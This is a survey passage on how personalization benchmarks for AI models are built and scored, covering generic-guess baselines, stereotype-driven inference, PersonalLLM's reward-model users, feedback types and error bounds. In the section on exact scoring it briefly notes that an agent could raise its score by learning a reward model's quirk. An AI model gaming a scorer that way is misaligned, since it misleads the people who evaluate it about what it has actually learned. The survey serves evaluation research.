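The result holds for any value of $J$, so a judge that overrates certain replies cannot help an unpersonalized model on average. Spohn and colleagues prove the general version for many traits and preferences, and also prove that the unpersonalized model wins exactly 50% of its comparisons if the random draw is symmetric. This protection is useful because judges can give high scores to replies that only appear personalized. When the researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information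 about the user, an ordinary personalization judge scored it 1.78, against 0.81 for a generic reply.

In the test, an unpersonalized version of Qwen-3.5-27B had 1.04 wins for every loss, close to the expected 1. The best of the main methods had 1.79 wins per loss, which means it won about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its ratio rose from 1.52 to 2.21 as the researchers increased the evidence from one conversation per user to four. A score that grows with the evidence is a sign of learning, since a generic guess doesn't improve when the agent sees more of the user. Even a model that received the correct style instruction had only 2.88 wins per loss, or 74%, so the practical maximum is well below 100%.

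But the hidden table is the same for every user in a run, and the methods train on scored replies from 4,000 other users. A method can learn that enthusiastic people in this run like persuasive replies, classify a new user as enthusiastic, and apply the rule. In effect, it has learned a stereotype that is true in the invented population. *APM* rules out the model's prior assumptions, but it does not test whether the model can learn that one enthusiastic user is an exception.

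### Questions that need the history

Another approach is to write many questions and discard those that a model can answer without knowing the user. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this filter to a large set of simulated conversations between chatbots and 1,000 invented users. The users rarely state their preferences. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat. At the end, the user makes a new request, and the model either writes a reply or chooses from four reasonable replies, only one of which suits this user. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model infers preferences from past conversations, not whether it learns from live feedback.

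A question passed only if a model could not answer it correctly without the conversation, the right option reflected the user's true preference, no wrong option did, and the text had no giveaways such as stock chatbot phrases. About 30% of the questions met all four conditions.

GPT-5 both wrote and checked the material, so a question counts as "unanswerable without the history" if GPT-5 could not answer it without the history. Another model with different assumptions might guess better. The filter also removes more questions about people with ordinary tastes, because their preferences are easier to guess. The remaining questions are therefore probably harder to guess than those a real chatbot would face.

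Even so, the filter did not remove the influence of generic priors. Jiang and colleagues had given their personas some preferences that fit a stereotype of the persona, some that went against it, and some that were neutral. Averaged over the OpenAI models they tested, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. Random choice among four options would give 25%, so the models beat chance by about 24 points on stereotypical preferences but only 8 on anti-stereotypical ones. The models, which included GPT-5-Chat and o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better overall.

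Stereotypes can help even with questions that a model can't answer blind, probably because the filter only blocks guesses about people in general. Once a model reads the history, it can work out what type of person the user is and guess from that. For example, if it learns that the user is a nurse, it can pick the option about yoga without having noticed any evidence that this nurse likes yoga. The question still passes the filter because the model couldn't have made that guess without the history.

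Other experiments suggest that models do reason this way. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had simulated users mention hobbies, foods and character traits associated with particular groups. Three small models inferred the users' gender and race from these cues. For some groups they did so even when the user had said otherwise. For example, a model took one user for a woman after he talked about clothing design, although he had introduced himself as male.

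A benchmark can catch this kind of guess by checking whether the evidence supports a model's claims about the user, regardless of whether they are true. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A judge then classified every claim in the answers. Claims that restated a fact or went one common-sense step beyond it were acceptable. Claims that relied on a stereotype or had no basis counted as over-inference, even if they matched the user's hidden profile.

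Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem is not limited to older or smaller systems. They over-inferred more about stereotypical users (44.8% of claims) than about users who defied stereotypes (37.0%), such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The rate also varied by task, from 27% to 59%. Some tasks more or less require models to invent details, since nobody can describe a person's apartment from three facts about their job and hobbies. The method also checks only what models write, so it cannot assess an agent that fetches a coffee without writing anything.

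### The same choice for different users

A benchmark can also present the same scene and request to users who want different things. An agent that cannot tell two such users apart can satisfy at most one of them. More generally, let $p_s(a)$ be the share of users for whom option $a$ is right in scene $s$. Over $S$ scenes, the highest score that such an agent can get is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_a\, p_s(a)$$

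A generic guess can score at most the average share of the most popular answer. Designers can calculate this limit before they test any agent, and unlike the no-memory baseline, it doesn't depend on how well a particular model guesses. PAHF controls for generic guessing within a single user, by repeating its scenes after the user's preferences change.

*WebRider* (2026) applies the idea to assistants that browse the web. Groups of about five personas make the same request but differ in, for example, how much they care about price or how thoroughly they want the assistant to check its sources. In about 15% of the pairs within these groups, the assistant passed with one persona and failed with the other, a difference that an average score would hide. When the assistant passes with both, it may have adapted to each persona, or one course of action may have suited both. Giving different users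 the same task is therefore informative only if their right answers conflict.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often users disagree in three datasets where the users, either people or programs, chose between two responses. They called a pair of responses contested if any user disagreed with the others, and highly contested if at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. They also calculated how often the majority's choice matched each user's own.

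| Dataset | Users | Contested | Highly contested | Majority matches the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Invented, with opposing tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | Five people comparing summaries | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

On TL;DR, a system that always predicts the majority's choice is right at least 81% of the time for every user, so personalization can add at most 19 points. The real limit is lower because people contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, and they call the gap between a non-personalized model and the user's own consistency the "room for personalization". If 0.9 means a 90% ceiling on accuracy, that room is only about 3 to 9 points on TL;DR.

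Personalized methods gained more where there was more room for improvement. The gains were largest on P-SOUPS, where the majority's choice is barely better than a coin toss. On TL;DR, nearly all methods did about equally well, whether personalized or not. Where users disagreed strongly, methods differed by up to 36%. A small gain can therefore mean either that a method failed to learn users' preferences or that those preferences were too similar for personalization to help much, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

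Choosing contested items solves this problem but can make personalization look more useful than it is. P-SOUPS has near-total disagreement because its designers built the users from opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. A gain there shows that a method can tell such users apart, but it greatly overstates the benefit to a typical person, because many everyday requests have an answer that almost everyone likes. Averages over users, in contrast, can hide how much some users would benefit. On Personal-LLM, the majority's choice matched one user's preference only 33% of the time, so a generic system would serve that user worse than a coin toss even if its average score looked respectable.

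### Should a benchmark make guessing useless?

A serious objection to all these controls is that real users have a lot in common, so an agent that knows what people usually want will serve a new user better than one that starts from nothing. Dong and colleagues found that data from other users can greatly speed up learning about a new one. On Personal-LLM, a method trained on other users came close to a model trained on a new user's full data after only 30 to 300 comparisons from that user. Advance information matters most when the agent has little else to go on. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalized conversation, evaluators preferred replies based on a user profile 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier dialogue, and 41.2% of the time when there was.

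A benchmark with unusual users can penalize sensible reasoning. Suppose 90% of people prefer coffee to tea, and tea drinkers are three times as likely as coffee drinkers to leave a coffee unfinished. An agent that knows both facts starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of coffee. One unfinished cup reduces the odds to 3 to 1, a second makes them even, and the agent switches to tea after a third. An agent that starts with even odds switches after one unfinished cup. If every user in the benchmark prefers tea, the second agent appears to learn three times as fast. With real users, three out of four of its switches after a first unfinished cup would be mistakes.

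Learning is hard to measure when a generic guess is usually right. Suppose 90% of users prefer coffee, the rest prefer tea, and each user asks for a drink ten times. An agent that always brings coffee scores 90%. An agent that also starts with coffee but learns perfectly from its first correction scores 99%. A modest difference in some unrelated skill could hide that nine-point gap. Among the tea drinkers alone, the first agent scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

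Users whose preferences are wrongly guessed are also the ones who most need personalization. A prior about their group can be as unhelpful to them as a prior about everyone. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that most models, when given a user's demographic profile, treated the user as a typical member of the group. An agent with good priors that it can't revise would do well on a realistic sample of users but keep failing the same minority.

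Both arguments are sound, but they are about measuring different things. A test with unpredictable preferences measures how well an agent learns from evidence, but not how well it combines that evidence with reasonable expectations or how satisfied an ordinary user would be. Researchers could measure both by including ordinary and unusual users in known proportions and reporting their scores separately. PersonaMem-v2 comes closest to this because it separates stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical preferences, but its users never respond to what the model does. PAHF has users who respond, but it does not break down its results by how easy each preference was to guess.

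## Which kinds of preference are tested, and what does the choice change?

The kind of preference partly determines how easily an agent can guess it and how much evidence the agent needs to learn it. One correction can reveal a favourite drink because it is a single fact, while a taste in prose may have no complete description. The table compares five kinds of preference that benchmarks use.

| Kind of preference | Example item | Evidence needed | Way to pass without learning it |
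|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed favourite | Fetch Avery's favourite drink | One answer or correction | Bring the most popular drink |
| List of acceptable features | Buy a television Priya would accept, or buy nothing | Her view of each value of each feature | Buy nothing, if most products fail |
| Rule that depends on context | Bring Alex a drink when Alex is drowsy | Choices made in that condition and outside it | Bring the usual favourite, if exceptions are rare |
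| Taste in writing style | Draft an email the user won't need to edit | Edits to several documents of the same sort | Write a conventional email |
| Habit never put into words | Suggest exercise to someone who keeps giving up the gym | Remarks scattered over several conversations | Pick the option that differs from the others |

A program can check favourites, feature lists and most context rules exactly, because the designer wrote down the right answer for every item. An email has no single right version, so a test of writing style has to measure something else, such as how much of the draft the user changes.

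Context rules are harder for an agent to learn than favourites, because it also has to learn when a preference applies. If Alex asks for herbal tea when drowsy, the agent still doesn't know what Alex wants at other times. *CUPID* (2025) tests only such rules. Each past session involves a context factor, such as a person, a place or a tool, and a preference the user has when that factor is present. For example, one user wants instructions broken into small numbered steps, with a check after each major section. The user criticizes the replies until one satisfies the preference, and the model under test has to infer from these sessions what the user wants in each context. The user's opening request names the factor, so a model could do well by searching old sessions for the same name and copying the feedback. That model might fail a user who has the same preference for a similar tool with a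 different name.

Even a preference the user really holds may not suit the occasion. A person who enjoys jokes in a chatbot's replies probably doesn't want any in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out stored preferences when writing to third parties. Models that followed preferences more faithfully also misapplied them more often, and neither stronger reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem. A benchmark that only covers occasions where a preference applies would reward models for applying it indiscriminately.

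Researchers often test writing preferences by having the user edit drafts. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes PRELUDE, a 2024 framework in which a language model uses a person's edits to its summaries and emails to try to write drafts that need less editing. The method that worked best in PRELUDE retrieved examples from similar contexts and inferred the user's preferences in a separate step before writing.

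*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses a task of this kind, with hidden descriptions such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". The description varies with the subject area of the source article, which the model has to recognize. One type of simulated user edits the draft to satisfy the whole description. Another fixes only a few points at a time, so the text it leaves unedited may still violate the description. Most people want a business email to be respectful and to have a greeting, so a model that knows only these conventions would need few corrections under the sample description and could pass without learning anything.

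Style preferences can also be explicit rules. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the average profile contains 43 rules about things like code formatting and how much intermediate reasoning to show. The profiles mark which rules conflict and which take priority. A single rule is easy to follow, but a user with 43 of them may be harder to serve than a user with one subtle preference.

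### One preference, four ways of revealing it

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters whether users state their preferences or only hint at them. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that come up in conversation and three more that a reader could deduce from those ten. Models read the finished conversations, so RealPref doesn't test learning from live feedback. Its main advantage is that it changes the evidence for a preference while keeping the preference the same.

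One user, for example, finds gym routines monotonous and would rather dance at community events. In the most explicit version, she says so in a single message. In the next, she says it just as plainly, but partway through a longer chat about weekend plans. In the third, she never uses words like "prefer" or "dislike", but remarks that the thought of a treadmill puts her to sleep. In the least explicit version, the evidence is spread over several conversations, in which she asks for help starting a gym routine and later reports that joining a flash mob dance was more fun than any gym session.

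The researchers mixed these conversations with unrelated chat and then asked a question such as how to stay active. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and were useful. Scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell as the evidence became less explicit, although their scores on the two implicit versions did not differ reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best when the user stated the preference directly. Scores for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B did not differ reliably between versions, perhaps because these models rarely used the preferences in any of them.

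The hints themselves were easy to understand. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite saw only the relevant conversation, it answered true-or-false questions correctly 97% of the time for the treadmill kind of hint and 95% for scattered hints. The main difficulty in the full test therefore seems to be noticing that an old remark matters to a new request. Two other results support this. With 142,000 tokens of conversation (a token is a word or part of one), the GPT-5 models did worse when more unrelated chat came after the hints. A one-sentence reminder to consult the user's preferences helped these models about as much as worked examples or a search of the history did.

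Turning hints into notes in advance may also help. In a small experiment, Qwen3-235B received the five passages from the history that best matched the question. It scored 4.45 for awareness of directly stated preferences and 3.70 for awareness of preferences conveyed through scattered hints. With Mem0, a memory system that condenses conversations into notes, it scored 4.48 and 4.29. But GPT-5 mini wrote those notes, so some of the improvement may come from a second model interpreting the hints.

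Multiple-choice questions can conceal these difficulties. Without reading the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the right option out of four 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from chance. In the exercise question, for example, the options are community dance events, gym classes, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule. The last three are routines, so a model can pick the dance events as the odd one out. This pattern is hard to avoid when a question tests a dislike, because each wrong answer has to include the disliked thing. When the model had to judge whether a single option suited the user, its accuracy without the conversation was 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from chance.

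Filtering out questions that a model can answer without the history seems to help. Jiang and colleagues did this and found that multiple-choice and free-form scores agreed closely. GPT-5 models correctly answered only 40% to 55% of questions about preferences that users had never stated.

RealPref also shows that two preferences about the same thing can call for different behaviour. A user may prefer guesthouses to hotels, dislike hotels, accept only guesthouses, or enjoy guesthouses without minding the alternatives. Under the scoring guide, an agent that suggests only hotels gets 1 out of 5 if the user accepts only guesthouses, but 3 if the user merely enjoys them. PAHF's shopping agent faces the same ambiguity when Priya says she prefers an OLED panel, since she may or may not accept another kind.

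### Preferences the agent has to work out

An agent can store "Avery's favourite drink is herbal tea" and look it up when Avery next asks for a drink. When nothing it has stored covers a request, the agent has to work out why the user holds the preferences it knows about, and whether the same reason applies to the new request. The distinction is not sharp. A note that someone hates routine exercise is enough to rule out a treadmill, but the agent needs some judgment to decide whether a weekly rowing club counts as routine.

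RealPref tests whether a model can infer unstated preferences from those a user has revealed, using three deduced preferences per user. For example, one user likes street food and fusion cooking but refuses fine dining, prefers quirky guesthouses to chain hotels, and experiments with unconventional make-up. From these preferences, GPT-4.1, which generated the data, deduced that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films. The model under test reads conversations that reveal the original preferences and then answers a question about films.

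Every model did worse on deduced preferences than on the original ones. When reminded to consult the user's preferences, the Qwen, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher on deduced preferences than they had on the original ones without a reminder, so much of their trouble came from not using what they had read. The GPT-5 models also improved with a reminder, but still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without one, so the inference itself seems to have been hard for them.

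The right answers are also less certain here, since many people who love street food also love blockbusters. The benchmark treats the film preference as correct because GPT-4.1 deduced it and a person found the deduction reasonable. Guo and colleagues told the model not to leap between unrelated areas of life, but inferring taste in films from taste in make-up comes close to that. A model could also reach the same answer by guessing what sort of person stays in quirky guesthouses. Sun and colleagues' test for unsupported claims might penalize this guess, so an agent could lose points on one benchmark for behaviour that another rewards.

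A new situation can have an exact answer if a formula defines the user's preferences. In the flight-booking task, four weights determined which flight a user would choose, even among flights the agent had never seen. PersonalLLM applies a similar idea to written replies.

### Users made from reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) offers the main alternative to writing users' likes and dislikes as rules. It represents each user as a formula that scores replies, and the highest-scoring reply counts as the one the user prefers.

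The benchmark has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight replies from leading chatbots of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers wanted all eight replies to be good, so that choosing among them would be a matter of taste. Ten existing reward models, which developers had trained to predict people's choices, then scored every reply. A simulated user combines the ten scores in a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. For user $i$, prompt $x$ and reply $y$,

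$$R^i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, RM_b(x,y)$$

where $RM_b(x,y)$ is the score from reward model $b$ and $w_b^i$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it.

An invented example with two reward models shows how this produces different tastes. Suppose the prompt asks what to try in Italy. Model A gives 3 points to a reply about pizza in Naples and 1 point to a reply about the Colosseum. Model B gives them 0 and 4 points. A user who gives weight $w$ to A and $1-w$ to B scores the replies as follows:

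$$\text{pizza: } 3w \qquad\qquad \text{Colosseum: } w+4(1-w)=4-3w$$

With a weight of 0.8 on A, the pizza reply wins by 2.4 to 1.6. With equal weights, the Colosseum reply wins by 2.5 to 1.5, because B's scores are further apart than A's. The preferred reply changes when the weight on A is $w=2/3$.

Zollo and colleagues draw the ten weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. The concentration parameter, $\alpha$, controls how uneven the weights tend to be. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, one weight makes up almost the whole total. When $\alpha$ is 1, every possible combination of weights is equally likely, and when it is very large, the weights are nearly equal.

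In the Italian example, when $\alpha$ is tiny, half the users follow A and choose pizza, while the other half follow B and choose the Colosseum. At $\alpha=1$, $w$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a third of the users choose pizza. When $\alpha$ is very large, every user's $w$ is close to 0.5 and nearly all choose the Colosseum. The designer can use $\alpha$ to set how much users disagree, and so how much an agent could gain from personalization.

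One way to describe a user's weights is to add up their squares. The total is 1 if the user follows a single reward model and 0.1 if all ten count equally. On average it is

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+10\alpha}$$

which gives 0.92 for $\alpha=0.01$, 0.70 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 0.55 for $\alpha=0.1$. Zollo and colleagues examined all three settings and used 0.05 in their learning experiments. At 0.01, users clustered tightly around the ten reward models.

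*LoRe* (2025) uses a still lower value, $\alpha=0.001$, for users it calls "very diverse", and the average is then 0.99. These users differ sharply, but there are effectively only ten types of them, so an agent can pass by working out which of ten reward models a user resembles, without learning anything more individual. The ten models are not fully independent either. In the list in the 2024 version by Zollo and colleagues, three come from the OpenAssistant project and another three from a single developer.

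### How varied are these users?

Zollo and colleagues had 1,000 simulated users choose their favourite of eight replies to each test prompt. Most users chose the same reply on only about half the prompts, and at least five of the eight replies were somebody's favourite on about 60%. For comparison, the researchers gave a single reward model 1,000 written personas and had it score the replies as each persona would. Most personas favoured the same reply on nearly 90% of prompts, and at least five replies were somebody's favourite on about 30%.

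The personas may have agreed so often because the same reward model simulated all of them and its biases affected every choice. The result shows that weighted users are more varied, but not that they are more realistic, since users who chose at random would be even more varied. Zollo and colleagues did find some sensible patterns, such as more disagreement among users about prompts with words like "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than about prompts starting with "who", "when" or "where". This means an agent has to learn when to personalize as well as how.

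Users who disagree about the best reply can still agree on most comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports how well models predicted which of two replies a PersonalLLM user would prefer. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the setting where users differ most, a single model shared by all users was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best personalized method. A score above 90% on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a method has learned anything about individuals.

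### Learning from a few examples, or from similar users

Zollo and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could pick up these tastes from a short history. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, a new prompt from each of 1,000 users, along with one, three or five earlier prompts on similar subjects. Each earlier prompt came with the reply the user had liked most, the one the user had liked least, or both. The researchers then scored the model's reply to the new prompt with that user's formula.

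Showing Llama 3 8B only the favourite replies worked best. Adding the disliked ones made the results worse, even though this gave the model more information about the user. Any examples were better than none, including disliked replies that the researchers had falsely labelled as liked. All eight chatbots were stronger than Llama 3 8B, so it could write better replies by imitating any of them, which means the improvement over no examples is not evidence of personalization.

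Disliked replies helped more when they were labeled correctly than when they were labeled falsely, which is some evidence that the model used the feedback. But the difference could partly reflect general quality. If the reply a user likes least is often one that most users dislike, avoiding it would help with any user.

In another experiment, new users' own histories were of little help because each contained just five prompts on random subjects. The researchers created a database of 10,000 other users with 50 prompts each and searched it for people with similar tastes. To compare tastes, they converted replies into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and averaged the difference between the replies each user liked and disliked. Llama 3 8B then received the three examples closest to the new prompt from the 20 most similar users.

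This worked slightly better than using the new user's own five prompts. Some of the gain may have come from better-matched topics, because 20 users with 50 prompts each provide far more examples to choose from than one user with five. But comparing liked with disliked replies found more useful examples than looking at either kind alone, which suggests that similar taste also helped.

In their eight-user version of the data, Dong and colleagues also found that giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using one model for everybody.

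### Exact answers or richer tastes

A television either has a panel that Priya accepts or it doesn't. If the agent buys the wrong one, the failure is clear, and the designer can trace it to a particular feature. Discrete features are therefore well suited to measuring how quickly an agent learns. But they describe a very simple kind of taste. Priya never accepts a worse panel in exchange for a better stand, and she never changes her mind because two features look good together.

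PersonalLLM partly avoids this trade-off. Its users have tastes that nobody could write down as a list, yet a formula can score any reply an agent produces. The scores are exact only relative to that formula, so if a reward model has a quirk, such as overrating a certain kind of opening, an agent can raise its score by learning the quirk. Mistakes are also hard to interpret, because there is no description of what the agent should have learned. For *PerSPL*, Xu and colleagues also used a dataset that keeps the weighted sum but replaces the reward models with people's ratings of five qualities. This makes the weights easier to understand, but a user's taste can vary in only five ways.

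*From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) combines open-ended and exact tasks. In some, the agent writes a plan or message that has to meet the user's hidden requirements. In others, it fills in the settings of a software tool, and each setting that should reflect the user's preferences scores 1 or 0. An agent that books a hotel with the right area, price range and room type but forgets that the user wants breakfast would score 0.75. Each setting has a clear right answer, but only because the designer decided in advance that four settings capture this user's taste in hotels.

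## What forms does feedback take, and what can an agent learn from each?

An agent that starts with no knowledge of a user can learn only from the user's responses, and some responses reveal far more than others. Suppose a user has one favourite among eight drinks, four of them hot, and the agent doesn't know which it is.

| Feedback | Example | Drinks that could still be the favourite |
|---|---|---|
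| Answer to an open question | "Herbal tea" | 1 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | "Yes, something hot" | 4 |
| Correction that names the right drink | "Not coffee, I like herbal tea best" | 1 |
| Correction that only rejects | "Not that one" | 7 |
| Choice among three drinks | Takes cocoa over coffee and water | 6 |
| Rating | Three stars out of five for coffee | 7 |

The last column omits some of what the agent can learn. A rating also shows roughly how much the user likes coffee, and a choice ranks cocoa above two other drinks. The forms also differ in timing. Asking a question interrupts the user but gets the agent an answer before it acts, while a correction arrives after the user has received the wrong drink.

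Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, offer three forms of feedback on the same event. Their benchmark, BELA, gives every product a score from 0 to 100 for how much a simulated customer would like it. One form of feedback is the regret, which is the best product's score minus the recommended product's score. Another is a star rating:

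$$\text{stars} = 5 \times \frac{\text{score of recommended product}}{\text{score of best product}}, \text{ rounded}$$

In the published example, a customer with curly hair scores a curl cream at 95, another curl product at 85 and a straightening cream at 15. If the agent recommends the product that scores 85, the regret is 10 and the customer gives four stars. Any product that scores 86 or more gets five stars, so the agent can't tell from a perfect rating whether it found the best one. It also can't learn from the regret or the rating what was wrong with a product. The third form of feedback is a written comment. The language model that writes it is given the regret and the three highest-scoring products, so the comment can hint at a better choice. One customer who was offered a smoothing product replied that she wanted something for hair care, such as a conditioning balm or oil.

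### Questions, corrections or both

Liang and colleagues compared four agents built on GPT-4o to measure how much questions and corrections each contribute. One agent had no memory, one could ask a question before acting but did not learn from corrections, one learned from corrections but could not ask questions, and the fourth, PAHF, did both. The scores come from the two test phases, in which users give no feedback, so they reflect only what each agent had already stored.

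| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The agents learned more from corrections than from questions in every test, even before preferences changed. One reason may be that a correction always concerns something the agent got wrong, whereas an agent has to detect that it is missing information before it can ask. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an agent asks a user called Kate for her favourite drink and learns that it is Coke. The next day Kate is sleepy, and the agent relies on her earlier answer and brings Coke without asking. It learns that she prefers tea when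 sleepy only after she complains.

Letting agents ask questions as well as receive corrections raised the household scores by only 2.6 points before the change and 0.5 after it, and each score has a margin of error of 1.2 to 1.7 points. Asking helped mainly during learning. On their first pass through the tasks, agents that could ask succeeded much more often than the agent that had to guess and wait for a correction. Users would appreciate this early success, but a test of stored knowledge doesn't measure it.

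The three agents with memory ranked in the same order when Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's model, the model playing the user, or the software that searches the notes, but the differences between them varied in size. When GPT-4.1 played the household users, an agent that also asked questions scored 7.2 points higher before the change than one that learned only from corrections. When GPT-4.1 was the agent's model, learning from corrections alone was enough for 81.3% of the original household tasks but only 36.0% of the shopping tasks. A better model evidently learned more from the household corrections, while the shopping tasks remained hard.

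### Why asking can be worse than having no memory

After the preferences changed, the household agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory. In the published transcript, it asks Avery about drinks once and stores the answer, herbal tea. It then stops treating requests for Avery's favourite drink as ambiguous, so when Avery switches to coffee, it keeps bringing herbal tea. Liang and colleagues found that this agent rarely asked anything during the relearning phase, although it was repeatedly wrong. The agent with no memory had no outdated notes to follow, and its guesses had become more accurate, possibly because some of the new preferences were easier to guess.

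The agent's instructions encourage this confidence. They require it to ask about anything subjective, but in one of the sample dialogues the agent has a note that the user's favourite is Coke and picks the Coke without asking. The agent might have discovered the change if it had been told to check occasionally whether old notes were still correct. The comparison shows the weakness of asking only when in doubt, and an agent that asked in more situations might do better.

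In the shopping tasks, the agent that could only ask improved to 56.0% after the change, plausibly for two reasons. Each question covers only one of a product's three features, so the agent's notes have gaps and it still has reasons to ask. Outdated notes can also lead to the right answer by accident. An agent that is wrong about Priya's tastes will often conclude that no television suits her and buy nothing, which may be correct more often after the change.

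### How many mistakes are unavoidable?

Liang and colleagues also prove two results about errors. The first concerns an agent that chooses between two actions in each of $T$ rounds. The right action switches once, at a randomly chosen round. The requests and scenes don't reveal the switch, and the agent is never uncertain, so it asks no questions.

If this agent also ignores corrections, it has no way to tell when the change happens. By round $t$, the change has happened with probability $t/T$. That is the agent's chance of being wrong if it sticks to the old action. If it switches to the new one, its chance of being wrong is $1 - t/T$. Even if it chooses the better action in every round, its expected number of errors is

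$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(\frac{t}{T},\, 1-\frac{t}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\left\lfloor \frac{T^2}{4} \right\rfloor$$

For 100 rounds, this is 25 errors. To do that well, the agent would have to know that a change was coming and switch halfway through without evidence. If it never switched, it would average 50.5 errors. An agent that learns from corrections makes at most one error, because the proof assumes that a single correction reveals the right action for all later rounds.

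The result depends on the agent having no doubts. An agent that knew a change would come at some random point would be completely unsure by round 50. Liang and colleagues define a round as ambiguous if even the best guess has at least a certain chance of being wrong, so by their definition this agent would have a reason to ask. If it checked with the user in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, it would ask ten questions and make 4.5 errors on average, without any corrections.

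The second result concerns users whose preferences don't change but whose requests are ambiguous in a share $\gamma$ of rounds. If the agent never asks, its errors grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous rounds. If it asks $k$ well-chosen questions in each of them, and each question has $m$ possible answers, its chance of error in that round is at most $m^{-k}$. Each question cuts the chance of error by a factor of $m$. For an agent that uses both kinds of feedback while preferences change $K$ times, the expected number of errors is at most

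$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

With 100 rounds, two changes, 40 ambiguous rounds and one four-answer question in each of those, the limit is $2 + 40/4 = 12$.

"Well-chosen" is a demanding condition here because the answers must be true and every possible answer must cut the chance of acting wrongly to at most $1/m$ of what it was. A question that splits the possibilities evenly can fail this condition. If four drinks are equally likely, a guess is wrong 75% of the time. Asking "Hot or cold?" when two of them are hot leaves a 50% chance of error, but the condition requires 37.5% or less. Asking "Which of these four?" meets the condition because the answer leaves no chance of error.

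*BED-LLM* (2025) presents a practical way to choose questions by their expected information gain, which is how much each question would reduce uncertainty on average. The method extracts a language model's beliefs about the possibilities, estimates the gain from each question, and asks the user the one with the highest estimate. For the four drinks, the gain is 2 bits for "Which one?", 1 bit for "Hot or cold?" and about 0.8 bits for "Is it herbal tea?". But the calculation relies on the model's beliefs, so an agent that was certain Avery wanted herbal tea would find no question about drinks worth asking.

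The assumption about corrections fits the household tasks, where Avery names the right drink, but it fits the shopping tasks poorly, where the program reports only the feature that ruled the product out. An agent may need several such corrections to find an acceptable television.

### Changed, vague and mistaken feedback

The household and shopping tasks simulate preference drift differently. The household tasks invert every belief, which makes the old notes wrong, but an agent that noticed the pattern could work out the new preferences from them. The shopping tasks reshuffle preferences at random, so there is no such pattern, but some old notes remain correct by chance. If a user accepts half the values of each feature, a value that was acceptable before the change has a 50% chance of being acceptable afterwards. Inversion is therefore harder on an agent that trusts its old notes, which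 may be another reason why the agent that could only ask did badly in the household tasks but not in the shopping tasks.

Neither method covers cases where a user's tastes stay the same but their needs change. Kaur and colleagues saw agents apply earlier feedback too rigidly in that situation.

The simulated users also say outright when their preferences change. Suppose Avery had said only "Coffee, please." The language model that checks feedback for changed preferences has instructions to answer "no" if the user is just adding information, and it might well do so here. The instructions for merging notes call for a summary that includes both the old and new information, so the agent could end up with a note that Avery likes herbal tea and coffee, which wouldn't help it choose between them.

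Mistaken feedback could do more damage. An agent that rewrites its notes after every complaint will replace a true preference with a false one whenever a user misspeaks. An agent that allows for mistakes is less easily misled, but it adapts more slowly. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that Avery prefers tea to coffee, and that users name the wrong drink 10% of the time. One request for coffee multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 9, from 5:95 to 45:95, which raises the probability to 32%. A second request raises it to 81%. This agent keeps bringing tea after a single mistaken request, but if Avery's preference really changes, it brings the wrong drink twice instead of once.

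Tsvilodub and colleagues tested mistaken feedback on the flight-booking task by replacing some of a user's five choices with random ones. They measured how often models trained for the task agreed with an ideal learner that saw the same choices. One random choice made no significant difference, but three reduced agreement. Agreement doesn't show how often the recommendations would have pleased the user, because the ideal learner learned from the same faulty evidence.

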